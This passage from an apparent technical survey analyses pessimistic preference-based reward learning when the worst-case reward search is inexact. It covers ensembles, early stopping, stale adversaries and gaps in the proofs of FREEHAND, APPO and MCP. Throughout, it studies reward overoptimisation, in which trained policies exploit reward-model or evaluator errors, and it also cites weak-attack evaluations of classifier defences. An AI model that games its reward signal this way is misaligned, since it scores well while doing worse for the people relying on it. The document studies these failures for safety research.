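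For some adversaries, we can calculate the fraction of the full worst-case reduction they find. Suppose the adversary tries only the 2d end points of the ellipsoid's principal axes and returns the worst. The axis with the largest reduction gives at least 1/√d of the full reduction, because the squares of the d axis reductions add up to the square of the full one. Enlarging the axes by a factor of √d therefore makes the method valid. The enlarged end points are the corners of a skewed octahedron that contains the original ellipsoid. Dani, Hayes and Kakade used a confidence region of this shape in 2008, and *Combinatorial Pure Exploration with Full-Bandit or Partial Linear Feedback* (2020) cites it as a precedent for replacing an ellipsoid with an easier set that contains it. The enlargement can increase the coverage term by a factor of order √d.

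Outside this setting, enlarging the set may not make up for the adversary's error. The adversary must still achieve the fraction α on the larger set, and one that takes a fixed number of steps of fixed length may move no farther than before. Any separate limits on the reward must also be loosened. For example, if u cannot go below −2, increasing the radius cannot lower A's value much further, and an adversary that finds half the possible reduction will still find only half. For a likelihood set, the margin ζ corresponds roughly to the square of a radius, so doubling the radius means multiplying ζ by about four. For neural rewards, there is no general rule for how the reduction grows with ζ, so no factor is known to be enough.

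Approximating the total value to within a fixed fraction gives a much weaker guarantee than approximating the reduction to within a fixed fraction. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, studied the optimistic version of this problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks the action with the highest plausible reward over an ellipsoid. They proved that if the learner only gets within a fixed ratio of the highest value each time, its average loss per round may never go to zero. More data shrink the uncertainty about a value but leave the value itself about the same size, so an error proportional to the value doesn't shrink. The same reasoning applies to pessimism. An error of (1 − α)·ρ·s(π) shrinks at the rate 1/√n as comparisons accumulate evenly, whereas an error of 10% of J_min(π) generally does not. A percentage of J also depends on the reference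 policy, because changing the reference shifts J.

### When the returned reward lies outside the confidence set

Some adversaries can return rewards outside R. The enlarged ellipsoid deliberately extends beyond R, and the penalty form, which minimises J(π, r) plus λ times a misfit to the data, has no boundary. V(π) can then be lower than J_min(π), making the gap δ(π) negative.

The lower bound is valid whenever V(π̂) ≤ J(π̂, r\*), whether or not the reward used to compute V(π̂) is plausible. Even a very implausible reward gives a valid bound if the policy's value under it is low enough. A reward in R, such as the fitted reward, can still give an invalid bound.

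For the penalty form, the size of the possible violation follows in two lines. Let the misfit be m(r) = L(r̂) − L(r), the amount by which r's log-likelihood falls short of the best. If r_π minimises J(π, r) + λ·m(r) exactly, then

J(π, r_π) + λ·m(r_π) ≤ J(π, r\*) + λ·m(r\*) ≤ J(π, r\*) + λζ,

because r\* is in R and so has a misfit of at most ζ. The misfit of r_π is never negative, so V(π) overstates the true value by at most λζ. An inner search that misses the penalised minimum by ε adds another ε.

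The coverage term is where leaving R causes trouble. The bound on the underestimate at the comparator relied on every member of R predicting the compared pairs well. A reward outside R comes with no such promise, and the adversary may return one that rates a good policy far too low. Suppose it answers D with a reward in which w = −2, against the evidence of 10,000 comparisons. The reported value of −2 is a valid lower bound, but D now ranks below C, and the rule returns the reference. The damage has a limit. The reference is worth zero under any reward, so if V is valid at the returned policy,

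J(π̂, r\*) ≥ V(π̂) ≥ −η.

If the worst-case step is too pessimistic, the learned policy may gain none of the comparator's advantage over the reference, but it cannot be more than η worse than the reference. That limit does not apply when the step is not pessimistic enough.

The developer can recover a coverage bound by recording the misfit of the reward returned for the comparator. A lemma that Zhan and colleagues use in their proof bounds the mean squared error on the compared pairs for any reward r in the class, whether or not it lies in R. Up to constants, the bound is κ²·(m(r) + ζ)/n, where m(r) is the misfit. Members of R have m(r) ≤ ζ, so their bound is at most 2ζ in units of κ²/n. A misfit of 7ζ raises this to 8ζ and about doubles the coverage term. Computing the misfit takes only one pass over the preference data, whereas computing the gap requires knowing the minimum. However, the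 comparator is often an unknown policy, such as the best one the data cover, so the developer needs a limit on the misfit that holds for all policies.

With a fixed λ, that limit does not come from the choice of ζ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that a penalty with a fixed multiplier only resembles a Lagrangian, since a true Lagrangian would also adjust λ until the constraint held. The resulting algorithm has different statistical behaviour, so a guarantee for the hard set does not automatically carry over to the penalty form, which needs its own proof.

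### Estimating J from samples

So far V(π) has been the exact value of the policy under the returned reward. For a language model, it is an average over sampled prompts and responses. Write Ĵ(π, r) for the sample average, and suppose it differs from J(π, r) by at most ξ for the policies and rewards that matter. Let the adversary minimise Ĵ over R to within ε. The error then enters the proof twice. At the comparator, the sample average may be ξ too low, which adds to the underestimate. At the returned policy,

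V̂(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂, r\*) + ε ≤ J(π̂, r\*) + ε + ξ,

where V̂ is the reported value computed on the sample. The loss is therefore at most U(π†) + η + ε + 2ξ, and the amount to subtract for validity is ε + ξ. With ξ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the loss bound rises from 0.17 to 0.27 and the correction from 0.05 to 0.10, which is the whole of D's true advantage.

The ξ at the comparator is harder to bound than the ξ at the returned policy. At the comparator, the adversary chooses the reward after seeing the sample, so the estimate must be accurate for all rewards in R at once. At the returned policy, the inequality uses the sample average only for r\*, which is fixed, though unknown. If the developer draws a fresh batch after training, the policy is fixed too, and the ordinary error bar for a single average is enough, however large the reward class. With the standard error of 0.03 from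 the previous section's batch of 1,000 responses, the one-sided 95% allowance is about 0.05. Reducing it to 0.005 takes 100,000 responses.

This works only with a fresh batch. If the policy was trained on the same sample, the outer step may have overfit to the sample's noise, so ξ has to hold for every policy that step could have chosen. Estimating the reference policy's value from samples adds another error. Zhan and colleagues suggest averaging over the N recorded responses and say this adds a loss of order √(log(1/p)/N), where p is the allowed failure probability. This loss shrinks at the same rate as the coverage term. Collecting more comparisons or samples does not reduce the adversary's error ε or the outer error η.

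## When does a weak search for the worst reward leave the policy optimistic?

The outer step maximises the reported value V(π), which is the exact pessimistic value J_min(π) plus the inner gap δ(π). A policy can score high on this sum because it does well under its worst reward, or because the adversary missed that reward. Take two policies, A and B, unrelated to the actions A and B of the earlier example:

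| Policy | True value | Exact pessimistic value | Inner gap | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The outer step would return A with an exact adversary, but it returns B with this approximate one. B loses 0.35 in true value, which is within the previous section's bound of 0.48. The developer also sees a reported value of 0.70 for B, although its true value is 0.35.

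### Why a small average gap proves little

Suppose the outer step chooses among 1,000 policies, of which 999 are like A and one is B. The average gap is about 0.02. A developer who measures the gap at 100 random policies has a 90% chance of missing B, but the outer step compares all 1,000 and always returns B.

Selection inflates the gap more when the outer step compares more policies and when large gaps are more common. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analysed a search that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score from several automated judges. If large errors in this average are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v, the expected error of the selected response is at most the mean error plus √(2v log K). The same bound applies to the inner gap under the same assumption. For example, if the gap has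 a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected gap at the selected policy is at most about 0.15 for 32 candidates and 0.21 for 1,000.

That growth is slow only because the assumption makes very large gaps extremely rare, and the assumption fails in the example with 999 policies like A and one B. Gradient training also adapts to the scores it has already received. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to such adaptive searches if the errors keep the same tails regardless of what the search has seen, but they warn that this condition can fail when a policy and its evaluator change together.

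The same problem arose earlier in research on image classifiers. An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier fail. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defined a model's obscurity to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack finds. This is the inner gap with losses in place of values. They suspected that many published defences looked robust only because the attacks used to test them were weak, so they tested five defences with stronger attacks.

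| Defence | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | below 10% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | slightly below 47% |
| Non-differentiable transformation | 15% | 0% |
| Random transformation | 36% | below 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% |

Four defences lost most or all of their apparent accuracy. Adversarial training was the exception. It is also the closest to a max-min method, because it trains the classifier on the failures that an attack finds. Optimising against an inexact adversary therefore doesn't always produce a large gap between apparent and actual performance. The size of the gap depends on which failures the search misses and whether the outer step can reach them.

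### A few rewards in place of the whole set

An ensemble compares a few reward models instead of searching all of R, so it can miss the worst reward. For example, suppose each reward differs from the fitted one by an error vector e of length at most 1 in 100 dimensions. Suppose also that each policy is described by a unit vector x, so that J(π, r) is the fitted value plus eᵀx. For each policy, an exact search finds e = −x, which lowers the policy's value by 1.

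Suppose an ensemble uses only five error vectors of length 1, drawn at random. For a random x, each product eᵀx has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the lowest of the five averages about −0.12. The ensemble therefore penalises the policy by about 0.12 on average, while an exact search would penalise it by 1. If x is at right angles to all five error vectors, the penalty is zero.

The outer step can reach such policies with little loss of fitted value. The directions at right angles to the five errors form a 95-dimensional space. If the fitted reward is unrelated to the five errors, the best policy in this space keeps about 97% of the highest fitted value and incurs no penalty. A policy can also gain from the ensemble. If x points along the sum of the five errors, every member gives it a value about 0.45 above the fitted value. Adding the fitted reward to the ensemble stops this gain but doesn't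 restore the missing penalty.

In the previous section, a larger confidence set made up for an adversary that always found a fixed fraction of the possible reduction. That doesn't work here because the fraction is zero for some policies, and multiplying the five errors by any factor leaves their products with x at zero. A list needs at least 101 errors to penalise every direction in 100 dimensions. If errors are added at random, the list would typically need more than ten million to give a penalty of 0.5 in a random direction. Using the 200 axis end points, as in the previous section, guarantees a penalty of at least 0.1 in every direction.

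Developers train each member of a real ensemble to fit the preference data, not to find a low value at the current policy, so the members aren't even random draws from R. Their lowest score can still be a useful lower bound. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of L models and treats their rewards as independent estimates of the true one. If each of five models overrates a given response with probability one half, all five overrate it with probability 1/32, so the minimum is a valid lower bound about 97% of the time for a response fixed in advance. But among 10,000 responses, all five models overrate about 310, and the outer step searches for high scores. The calculation also assumes independent errors, which are unlikely when models share the same data and pretraining.

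### Local minima in the weights

The second section showed, with a single network unit, that gradient descent on the weights can stop far from the worst reward. To see how the outer step uses such a failure, add a benefit on which all plausible rewards agree:

r = 0.1z − max(0, θz − 1), with θ between 0 and 3.

As before, z is a feature of the response. The data include no responses with z above 0.3, so they don't constrain θ. The fitted value is θ = 0.5, and the reference policy has z = 0.

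Under the worst reward, θ = 3, the value of a policy rises until z = 1/3 and then falls steeply, so the exact method returns z = 1/3, with a pessimistic value of about 0.03. An adversary that starts gradient descent from θ = 0.5 finds a nonzero slope only if z is greater than 2. Otherwise it fails to find the worst reward, returns θ = 0.5 and reports a value of 0.1z. Once z exceeds 2, the search reaches θ = 3 and the reported value drops sharply. The outer step therefore raises z to just under 2, where the reported value is about 0.2 but the exact pessimistic value is about −4.8.

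Random restarts work well in this example. At z = 2, five starts drawn uniformly from the range of θ all miss the slope only about once in 8,000 tries. Restarts can be much less effective when there are many weights. If the low reward appeared only when each of 50 weights lay in the upper two thirds of its range, a random start would land there less than once in 500 million tries.

Uesato and colleagues started their attacks from random points for this reason. They also estimated slopes from finite changes in random directions, which can detect a drop beyond a flat stretch. In the one-unit example at z = 1, moving θ from 0.5 to 1.1 lowers the reward by 0.1, although the gradient at 0.5 is zero.

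### Too few steps

Stopping early causes a gap even if the problem is convex and more steps would reach the minimum. In the four-action example from the first section, the data determine w precisely but hardly constrain u, and A's value depends on u. Suppose the adversary starts from the fitted values u = 2 and w = 0.1. Each step moves the weights by 0.1 times the gradient, then returns them to the confidence set if they have left it.

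| Steps | Reported value of action A | Reported value of action D | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 0.10 | A |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.05 | A |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | A |
| 30 | −0.94 | 0.05 | D |
| 40 | −1.93 | 0.05 | D |

For D, the adversary finishes after one step because it only has to move w by about 0.05. For A, it has to move u from 2 to −2, which takes 40 steps. The search is therefore slowest for the policies that the data cover worst, where stopping early does the most harm. A developer who tuned the number of steps on well-covered policies would conclude that one step is enough, and the max-min rule would then choose A, whose true value is −0.9.

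### Answers that go stale

To save computation, many adversaries start their search from the previous reward error they found instead of from the fitted reward. This helps if the policy has barely changed, but that error was computed for an older policy. Suppose the reward errors fill a disc of radius 1 and each policy is a unit vector in the plane. The worst error points opposite to the policy and lowers its value by 1. If the policy then turns by 60 degrees and the adversary keeps the old error, the computed penalty is only 0.5. At 90 degrees the penalty is zero, and beyond that the old error raises the policy's value.

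The outer step widens this angle because turning away from the old direction raises the reported value. If the policy turns 5 degrees per update and the adversary only 3, the penalty vanishes after 45 updates. Such errors can average out over many rounds in convex problems, as a later section explains.

With neural rewards, the reward the adversary found earlier can remain a local minimum after the policy changes. Suppose R contains one group of rewards that penalise long answers and another that penalise flattery, and no downhill path leads from one to the other. While the policy writes long answers, the adversary finds a reward in the first group. The policy then learns to write short, flattering answers. Small gradient steps keep the adversary in the first group, whose penalties no longer apply to the policy's answers.

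Uesato and colleagues found an extreme version of this failure in classifiers. Some evaluations test a classifier on image changes that an attack found for a different model. One defended classifier lost almost no accuracy under such a reused attack, but an attack computed for that classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### A relaxation with measured errors

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), work they first presented in 2009, Regan and Boutilier measured how an inexact inner search affects the outer result. In their problems, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the user specifies the rewards only through linear constraints, such as upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state.

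Their criterion is maximum regret, whereas pessimistic methods use the worst-case value. A policy's regret under a reward r is the value of the best policy for r minus the policy's own value. The adversary searches for the feasible reward that maximizes this regret, and the outer step searches for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

Using regret instead of J makes the inner step much harder. J is linear in r, so minimising it under linear constraints is a linear program. Regret involves the value of the best policy for r, which is a maximum of linear functions and so convex in r. A local search that maximises a convex function can stop at the wrong corner of the feasible set. Regan and Boutilier therefore used a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each action in each state to record the best policy's choices. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for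 Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof that computing the policy with the smallest maximum regret is NP-hard.

The exact method alternates between two programs. The outer program finds the policy whose largest regret over a list of rewards is smallest, and the inner program finds the reward under which that policy has the most regret. If this regret exceeds the policy's regret under every reward on the list, the method adds the new reward and repeats. Otherwise it stops, and the policy is optimal.

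To save time, Regan and Boutilier let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns the inner program into a linear one. Its objective value is then unreliable, but the reward it returns still satisfies the user's constraints. They solve the ordinary decision problem for this reward and compute the policy's regret under it. The policy's regret may be higher under another feasible reward, so the procedure may understate the maximum regret but cannot overstate it. The method can therefore stop too soon, because a reward worse than those already on the list may exist even when the search finds none. Regan and Boutilier note that convergence is no longer guaranteed and that the outer program's value is only a lower bound on the smallest achievable maximum regret.

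The errors were small in experiments. Over 100 runs on randomly generated problems, the relative error in maximum regret did not grow with the number of states. With the relaxation inside the full method, the error in the final minimax regret averaged well under 10%. The second result is stronger evidence than the first because the outer program could exploit the relaxation's errors. But both results are averages, and measuring the errors requires problems small enough to solve exactly. An accurate estimate of minimax regret also doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the true minimax regret is 10, the method could report 9.5 and return a policy whose maximum regret is 15.

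Oh and Kim worked on an exact alternative, which lists every policy that is optimal for some feasible reward and solves one linear program for each policy. The list can be very long, and an incomplete list again understates the regret.

Other relaxations can overestimate the worst case but not underestimate it. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) considers environments whose costs and transitions are uncertain but stay fixed during an episode. Its method lets an adversary change the costs and transitions every few steps. The adversary then has more freedom than the real uncertainty allows, so the computed regret is never below the true maximum over the environments considered, and the resulting policy may be too cautious.

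That safety holds only for the environments on the list. Rigter and colleagues planned with 15 sampled environments in a medical treatment task and tested the policies on 100 others. The method with the lowest average maximum regret on the 15 planning environments ranked second on the 100 test environments.

### What happened with ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" score of every answer. They trained ensembles of five smaller models on its preferences, in some runs after flipping 25% of the labels. The five members had the same pretraining and data, and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. The pessimistic rule gave each answer the lowest of its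 five scores.

The first tests used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. When answers were ranked by the lowest of the five scores, the true score never fell as n rose to 12,500, but when they were ranked by the average, it did fall if the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single models without label noise, and up to about 75% higher with it.

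Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the minimum rule reduced it but did not eliminate it. A small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

These results fit the selection effect. The five members stay fixed while the policy trains, so the adversary can only choose among rewards that existed before training began. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, where the members were trained on similar answers and large gaps are probably less common. Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, while a fifth usually added little. That doesn't show that five members cover R, because a new member also adds little if it resembles the others.

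Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much this resemblance matters. They pretrained five language models of each size with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracies on held-out data were almost the same, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But for two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

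They then used reward models to select summaries, and used a larger reward model to judge how often the selected summary beat one from the initial policy.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Average of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The two ensembles were the same size and used the same preference data, so the difference between them comes from pretraining. An incomplete list of plausible rewards would produce this pattern, since models with the same pretraining represent a narrower part of R. The evidence is indirect, though, because these ensembles averaged their scores instead of searching for the worst one.

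Eisenstein and colleagues also tried taking the minimum over the ensemble and found it worse overall, though slightly better than the average for smaller models on the summarisation task. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues attribute such results to ensembles with too few members or members that are too correlated, and point out that the minimum discards everything the other members contribute.

Taking a minimum over reward models also requires the models to share a zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If the models' zero points for a prompt differ by more than their real disagreements, the minimum always selects the model with the lowest zero point, and the ensemble acts like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

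Recent experiments had similar results. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several evaluator models scored a language model's solutions to grade-school maths problems, and the combined score served as its reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same late collapse occurred with a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges' scores to select one of 32 solutions to such problems. Selecting by the minimum score gave a correct solution for 10.8% of the test prompts and selecting by the average for 10.0%, a difference of one prompt in 120. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%. Five judges improved on single judges by 2.8 percentage points on average and overstated the quality of the selected solution by less. The model that wrote the solutions was small and solved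 only 3% of the problems, so these results may not carry over to stronger models.

### Missed rewards and shared errors

No rule for combining an ensemble's reward models can correct a mistake that all of them make. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a policy for helpfulness against an ensemble raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. The individual reward models showed the same tendencies, so taking their average or minimum could not correct the problem.

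When five members share an error, an inner gap may or may not be the cause. If R contains a reward that fits the data and penalises the bad answers, there is a gap, and a better search would find that reward. If every reward in R overrates those answers, the gap is zero and the true reward lies outside R. Even an exact search would then return too high a value, and only different data or a different class of rewards could help.

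For lists, the first explanation is plausible. They were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, at around 8%, so the comparisons seem to contain little evidence for or against them. A reward that penalises lists would probably fit almost as well as the members do. Equal shares don't settle this, since lists could still affect the choice between otherwise similar answers. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but much shorter than those the trained policy wrote. A reward that rises with length over the range of the data and falls beyond it would explain the same choices. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their data, but an exact adversary could choose a different extrapolation.

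The second explanation may account for part of what Coste and colleagues observed. Their judge had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models in their main experiments had 44 million, which may be too few to represent the judge's preferences. If so, some of the remaining overoptimisation could persist even with an exact search over R.

The members' scores alone can't show how large a shared error is. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary function, with mean zero over the candidate responses, to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error. This changes the shared error but leaves every score, and therefore every disagreement between judges, the same. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or exact checks of the answers. Even that evidence does not reveal whether the error comes from the search or the set. A reward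 that fits the data well enough to belong to R and gives the policy a lower value than the one reported would prove that at least part of the error is an inner gap.

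## What do published proofs assume about the worst-case step?

The main theorems on pessimistic preference learning don't cover searches for the worst-case reward that stop early, start in the wrong place or check only a short list. The bound for FREEHAND, the max-min method of Zhan and colleagues, assumes an exact minimum. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) introduced APPO, and *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduced MCP. Both methods replace the set of plausible rewards with a penalty, and both have a theorem and a neural-network implementation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling and penalises each response separately, without searching over rewards.

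| Method | Worst-case step as written | What the theorem supposes | What runs in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Minimise J(π, r) over the confidence set | The exact minimum for every policy | A penalised version, suggested but outside the theorem |
| APPO | Minimise J plus a penalty for leaving the fitted reward | The exact minimiser on the sample in every round | One gradient step per policy update |
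| MCP | The same, with the worst transition model as well | The exact minimiser in every round | A search restarted from the fitted models, with rollouts of about two steps |
| Caution | Subtract an uncertainty estimate from each score | An idealised model of how the estimator trains | A predictor network trained on sampled responses |

### From a hard set to a penalty

FREEHAND's worst-case step becomes harder when the environment's dynamics are unknown. The method then needs a confidence set of transition models as well, and the adversary has to find the worst reward and the worst dynamics together, inside the search over policies. Kang and Oh call this nested problem nearly intractable and replace it with a game played in rounds. In round t the policy π_t is fixed, and the adversary minimises

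F_t(r) = J(π_t, r) + λ · dist(r).

Here dist(r) measures how far r is from the fitted reward r̂. It takes pairs of trajectories from the reference policy, which need no preference labels, computes the reward difference within each pair under r and under r̂, and averages the absolute gap between the two. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with a high value under the returned reward r_t. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture, which picks one of the T policies at random and follows it for a whole episode.

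Kang and Oh point out that using the loss in average log-likelihood as the penalty instead gives no guarantee without a properly chosen multiplier. Suppose a reward differs from r̂ by about x on the recorded pairs and, under coverage, this can lower the comparator's value by up to Cx. Near the best fit, the log-likelihood loss grows like ax² for some constant a. With multiplier λ, the penalty leaves Cx − λax² uncovered, which can be as large as C²/(4λa). With C = 2, λ = 20 and a = 1/8, that is 0.4 units of reward at any sample size, so λ would have to grow with the data to shrink this error. The absolute gap grows in proportion to x, so a fixed λ ≥ C covers all of Cx.

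The game comes from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards. Kang and Oh took the idea of alternating updates from work including ATAC (Cheng et al., 2022) and RAMBO (Rigter et al., 2022). Wang and Zhou took parts of their analysis of the policy update from a paper on Bellman-consistent pessimism (Xie et al., 2021). In MCP, that analysis bounds the policy's regret and leaves out the adversary's error. CPPO (Uehara and Sun, 2021) is closer to FREEHAND because it uses a confidence set, though Zhan et al. note that the two methods construct their sets very differently.

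### The penalty-form proof with a solver error

APPO's proof still works if the adversary makes an error, as long as the error appears in the bound. Suppose that in round t the adversary returns a reward r_t with

F_t(r_t) ≤ F_t(r\*) + ε_t.

Let C be the largest ratio between the probability of a trajectory under the comparator π† and its probability under the reference policy. For any reward r, the values J(π†, r) and J(π†, r̂) differ by at most C·dist(r), because the average of any nonnegative quantity over the comparator's trajectories is at most C times its average over the reference policy's trajectories.

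The loss in round t splits into four parts:

J(π†, r\*) − J(π_t, r\*)
= [ J(π†, r\*) − J(π†, r̂) ]  (fitting error)
+ [ J(π†, r̂) − J(π†, r_t) ]  (adversary's effect on the comparator)
+ [ J(π†, r_t) − J(π_t, r_t) ]  (policy regret)
+ [ J(π_t, r_t) − J(π_t, r\*) ]  (overestimate of the current policy).

The fitting error is at most C·dist(r\*), and the adversary's effect on the comparator is at most C·dist(r_t). For the overestimate, write out the condition on r_t and rearrange it:

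J(π_t, r_t) − J(π_t, r\*) ≤ λ·dist(r\*) − λ·dist(r_t) + ε_t.

The term −λ·dist(r_t) cancels the adversary's effect on the comparator if λ ≥ C. An adversary that moves far from r̂ may badly underrate the comparator, but it does so only if it lowers the current policy's value by at least as much as the penalty it incurs, up to ε_t. Averaging over the T rounds gives

loss of the mixture ≤ (C + λ)·dist(r\*) + average policy regret + average of ε_t.

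For example, suppose C = λ = 2, dist(r\*) = 0.02 and the average policy regret is 0.03. The bound is 0.11 if the adversary is exact, and an average inner error of 0.05 raises it to 0.16.

The condition compares r_t only with r\*, so r_t may be far from the minimiser. As with the hard set, this helps the proof more than it helps the developer, who doesn't know r\*. If an adversary always returned r̂, its penalty would be zero, and ε_t would be the amount by which r̂ overrates the current policy, minus λ·dist(r\*). For action A in the four-action example, ε_t would be about 3 units, all of which would enter the bound as error.

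The bound depends on the average error over the rounds, whereas a guarantee for the hard set needs a limit on the gap at every policy the outer step might return. An error of 3 in one of 1,000 rounds adds only 0.003 to the average. But the policy moves towards high reported values, so it may settle where the adversary fails and repeat the error in every later round. The average also applies only to the mixture, so low errors in earlier rounds don't limit the error of the last policy. Both implementations use the latest policy.

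If λ is smaller than C, the term (C − λ)·dist(r_t) stays in the bound. This can easily happen because C depends on probability ratios for whole trajectories. If the comparator is twice as likely as the reference policy to take each of 25 actions in a trajectory, the ratio for that trajectory is 2^25, or about 34 million. Wang and Zhou's coverage constant depends only on the errors possible for rewards in the class. It is never larger than C when the reference policy collected the data, and it can be much smaller.

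### What the error term in APPO covers

Kang and Oh write that APPO approximately solves its inner problem, but the approximation is statistical. It does not mean that the theorem allows for an imperfect solver, even though part of their appendix is headed "Optimization error".

When the dynamics are unknown, APPO's adversary searches over value functions instead of rewards. A value function f implies a reward equal to f at the current step minus the expected value of f at the next step. J(π_t, r) is then the difference between f at the policy's action and f at the recorded action, averaged over recorded states and summed over steps. The adversary can therefore estimate J from the data without running the policy.

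Lemma D.1 in the appendix compares the function that the adversary returns with the value function of π_t under the true reward. The proof switches from the expected objective to its sample version, compares the two functions on the sample, and switches back. Each switch adds an error of ε_approx, which depends on the number of unlabelled trajectories and the accuracy of the learned transition model. The comparison on the sample adds no error because the proof assumes that the returned function minimises the sample objective exactly. If the solver misses that minimum by ε_t, the lemma's error rises from 2ε_approx to 2ε_approx + ε_t, and the rest of the proof still works. This extension takes one line, but the published theorem assumes an exact solver.

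The sampling error also depends on the number of rounds, T, even with an exact adversary. The policy in round t is built from all the earlier value functions, so the sample averages must be accurate for a class of policies that grows with T, and the bound on ε_approx grows as √T. To halve the target loss, APPO needs four times as many rounds and comparisons, and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories.

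### What MCP's optimisation error leaves out

In MCP, the adversary chooses a reward and a transition model together, with a separate penalty for deviating from each fitted model. Wang and Zhou use the exact minimum to prove a lower bound on the true value of π_t. The bound equals the value under the returned pair, adjusted for the reference policy, minus the penalties that the true reward and true dynamics would incur. This is the validity property from the first section with some slack. If the adversary's solution is ε_t above the minimum, the lower bound drops by ε_t.

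Their theorem includes an optimisation error that shrinks as 1/√T. They describe it as well controlled and conclude that the statistical errors mainly determine the guarantee. But this term measures only how well the policy updates do against the models the adversary returned, so running more rounds reduces it without changing ε_t.

The proof has another difficulty, even with an exact adversary. After proving the lower bound, it drops the penalty on the returned reward, so it must show in some other way that this reward agrees with the true one on the recorded pairs. To do this, it applies a bound from Zhan and colleagues to every reward in the class. That bound is small only for rewards that fit the preference data nearly as well as r̂, and the minimiser of a penalised objective need not be one of them. Suppose the penalty weight is 2 and the current policy has a coverage constant of 50.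 A reward that differs from r̂ by 0.1 on the average pair incurs a penalty of 0.2 but can lower the policy's value by up to 5, so the exact minimiser may be far from any reward the data support.

Keeping the penalty term repairs the argument for the reward, because the term cancels as it does in APPO's proof if the weight is at least the coverage constant. The argument for the transition model has a related gap, since it limits the size of a difference in value with an inequality that bounds the difference from only one side. The theorem may well hold in some corrected form, but the proof as printed doesn't establish it. Wang and Zhou also prove versions for dynamics with special structure, such as a next state that is linear in known features. These versions improve the coverage constants but use the same exact worst-case step.

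### What the implementations run

APPO's practical version takes one gradient step on the adversary's value networks for each policy step, using a batch of 256 transitions and 16 pairs of trajectory segments. The networks continue from their previous weights, so the adversary may be stale, as described in the previous section. Kang and Oh set the policy's learning rate to one tenth of the adversary's, which they found made training more stable and which should help the adversary keep up. Whether such slow tracking supports a guarantee depends on regret, which the next section discusses. The practical version also replaces the transition model with the recorded next state.

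MCP's practical version instead restarts the adversary from the fitted models in every round. Wang and Zhou don't say how many gradient steps follow, but they report that the adversary accounts for 24.2 minutes per 100,000 training steps. If every training step includes one search, each search takes about 15 milliseconds, probably enough for only a few gradient steps. A search that short can't get far from the fitted reward, so it risks the same early-stopping error as in the four-action example.

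One of their experiments suggests that the adversary does move. On a task in which a robot arm pulls a lever, the policy made little progress when they set either penalty weight to zero. Excessive pessimism seems a likelier cause than the over-optimism they say the penalties prevent, because removing a penalty gives the adversary more freedom to lower values. Under either explanation, the search must move far enough for the penalty to matter, but the experiment can't show how close it comes to the minimum.

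### How large is a small error in the loss?

APPO's code multiplies the adversarial term by λ = 0.03 and leaves the distance term unweighted, whereas the theorem multiplies the distance. Kang and Oh say this loses no generality, which is true of the exact minimiser, because multiplying an objective by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum is. But we have to divide an error in the trained loss by 0.03 to convert it into units of value, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.33.

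Even that figure is for a single step, because the code averages the adversarial term over transitions, while J in the theorem sums it over an episode. Kang and Oh use a discount factor of 0.99, which weights rewards as if an episode lasted about 100 steps, so the same 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 33 in the return. Their reward networks output between −1 and 1 per step, so returns can only range from −100 to 100.

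Such an error would not be visible on a training curve. If the absolute gap in the distance term varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over a batch of 16 pairs has a standard error of 0.05, five times the error itself. The loss may therefore look flat even when the inner error is large enough to make the bound useless.

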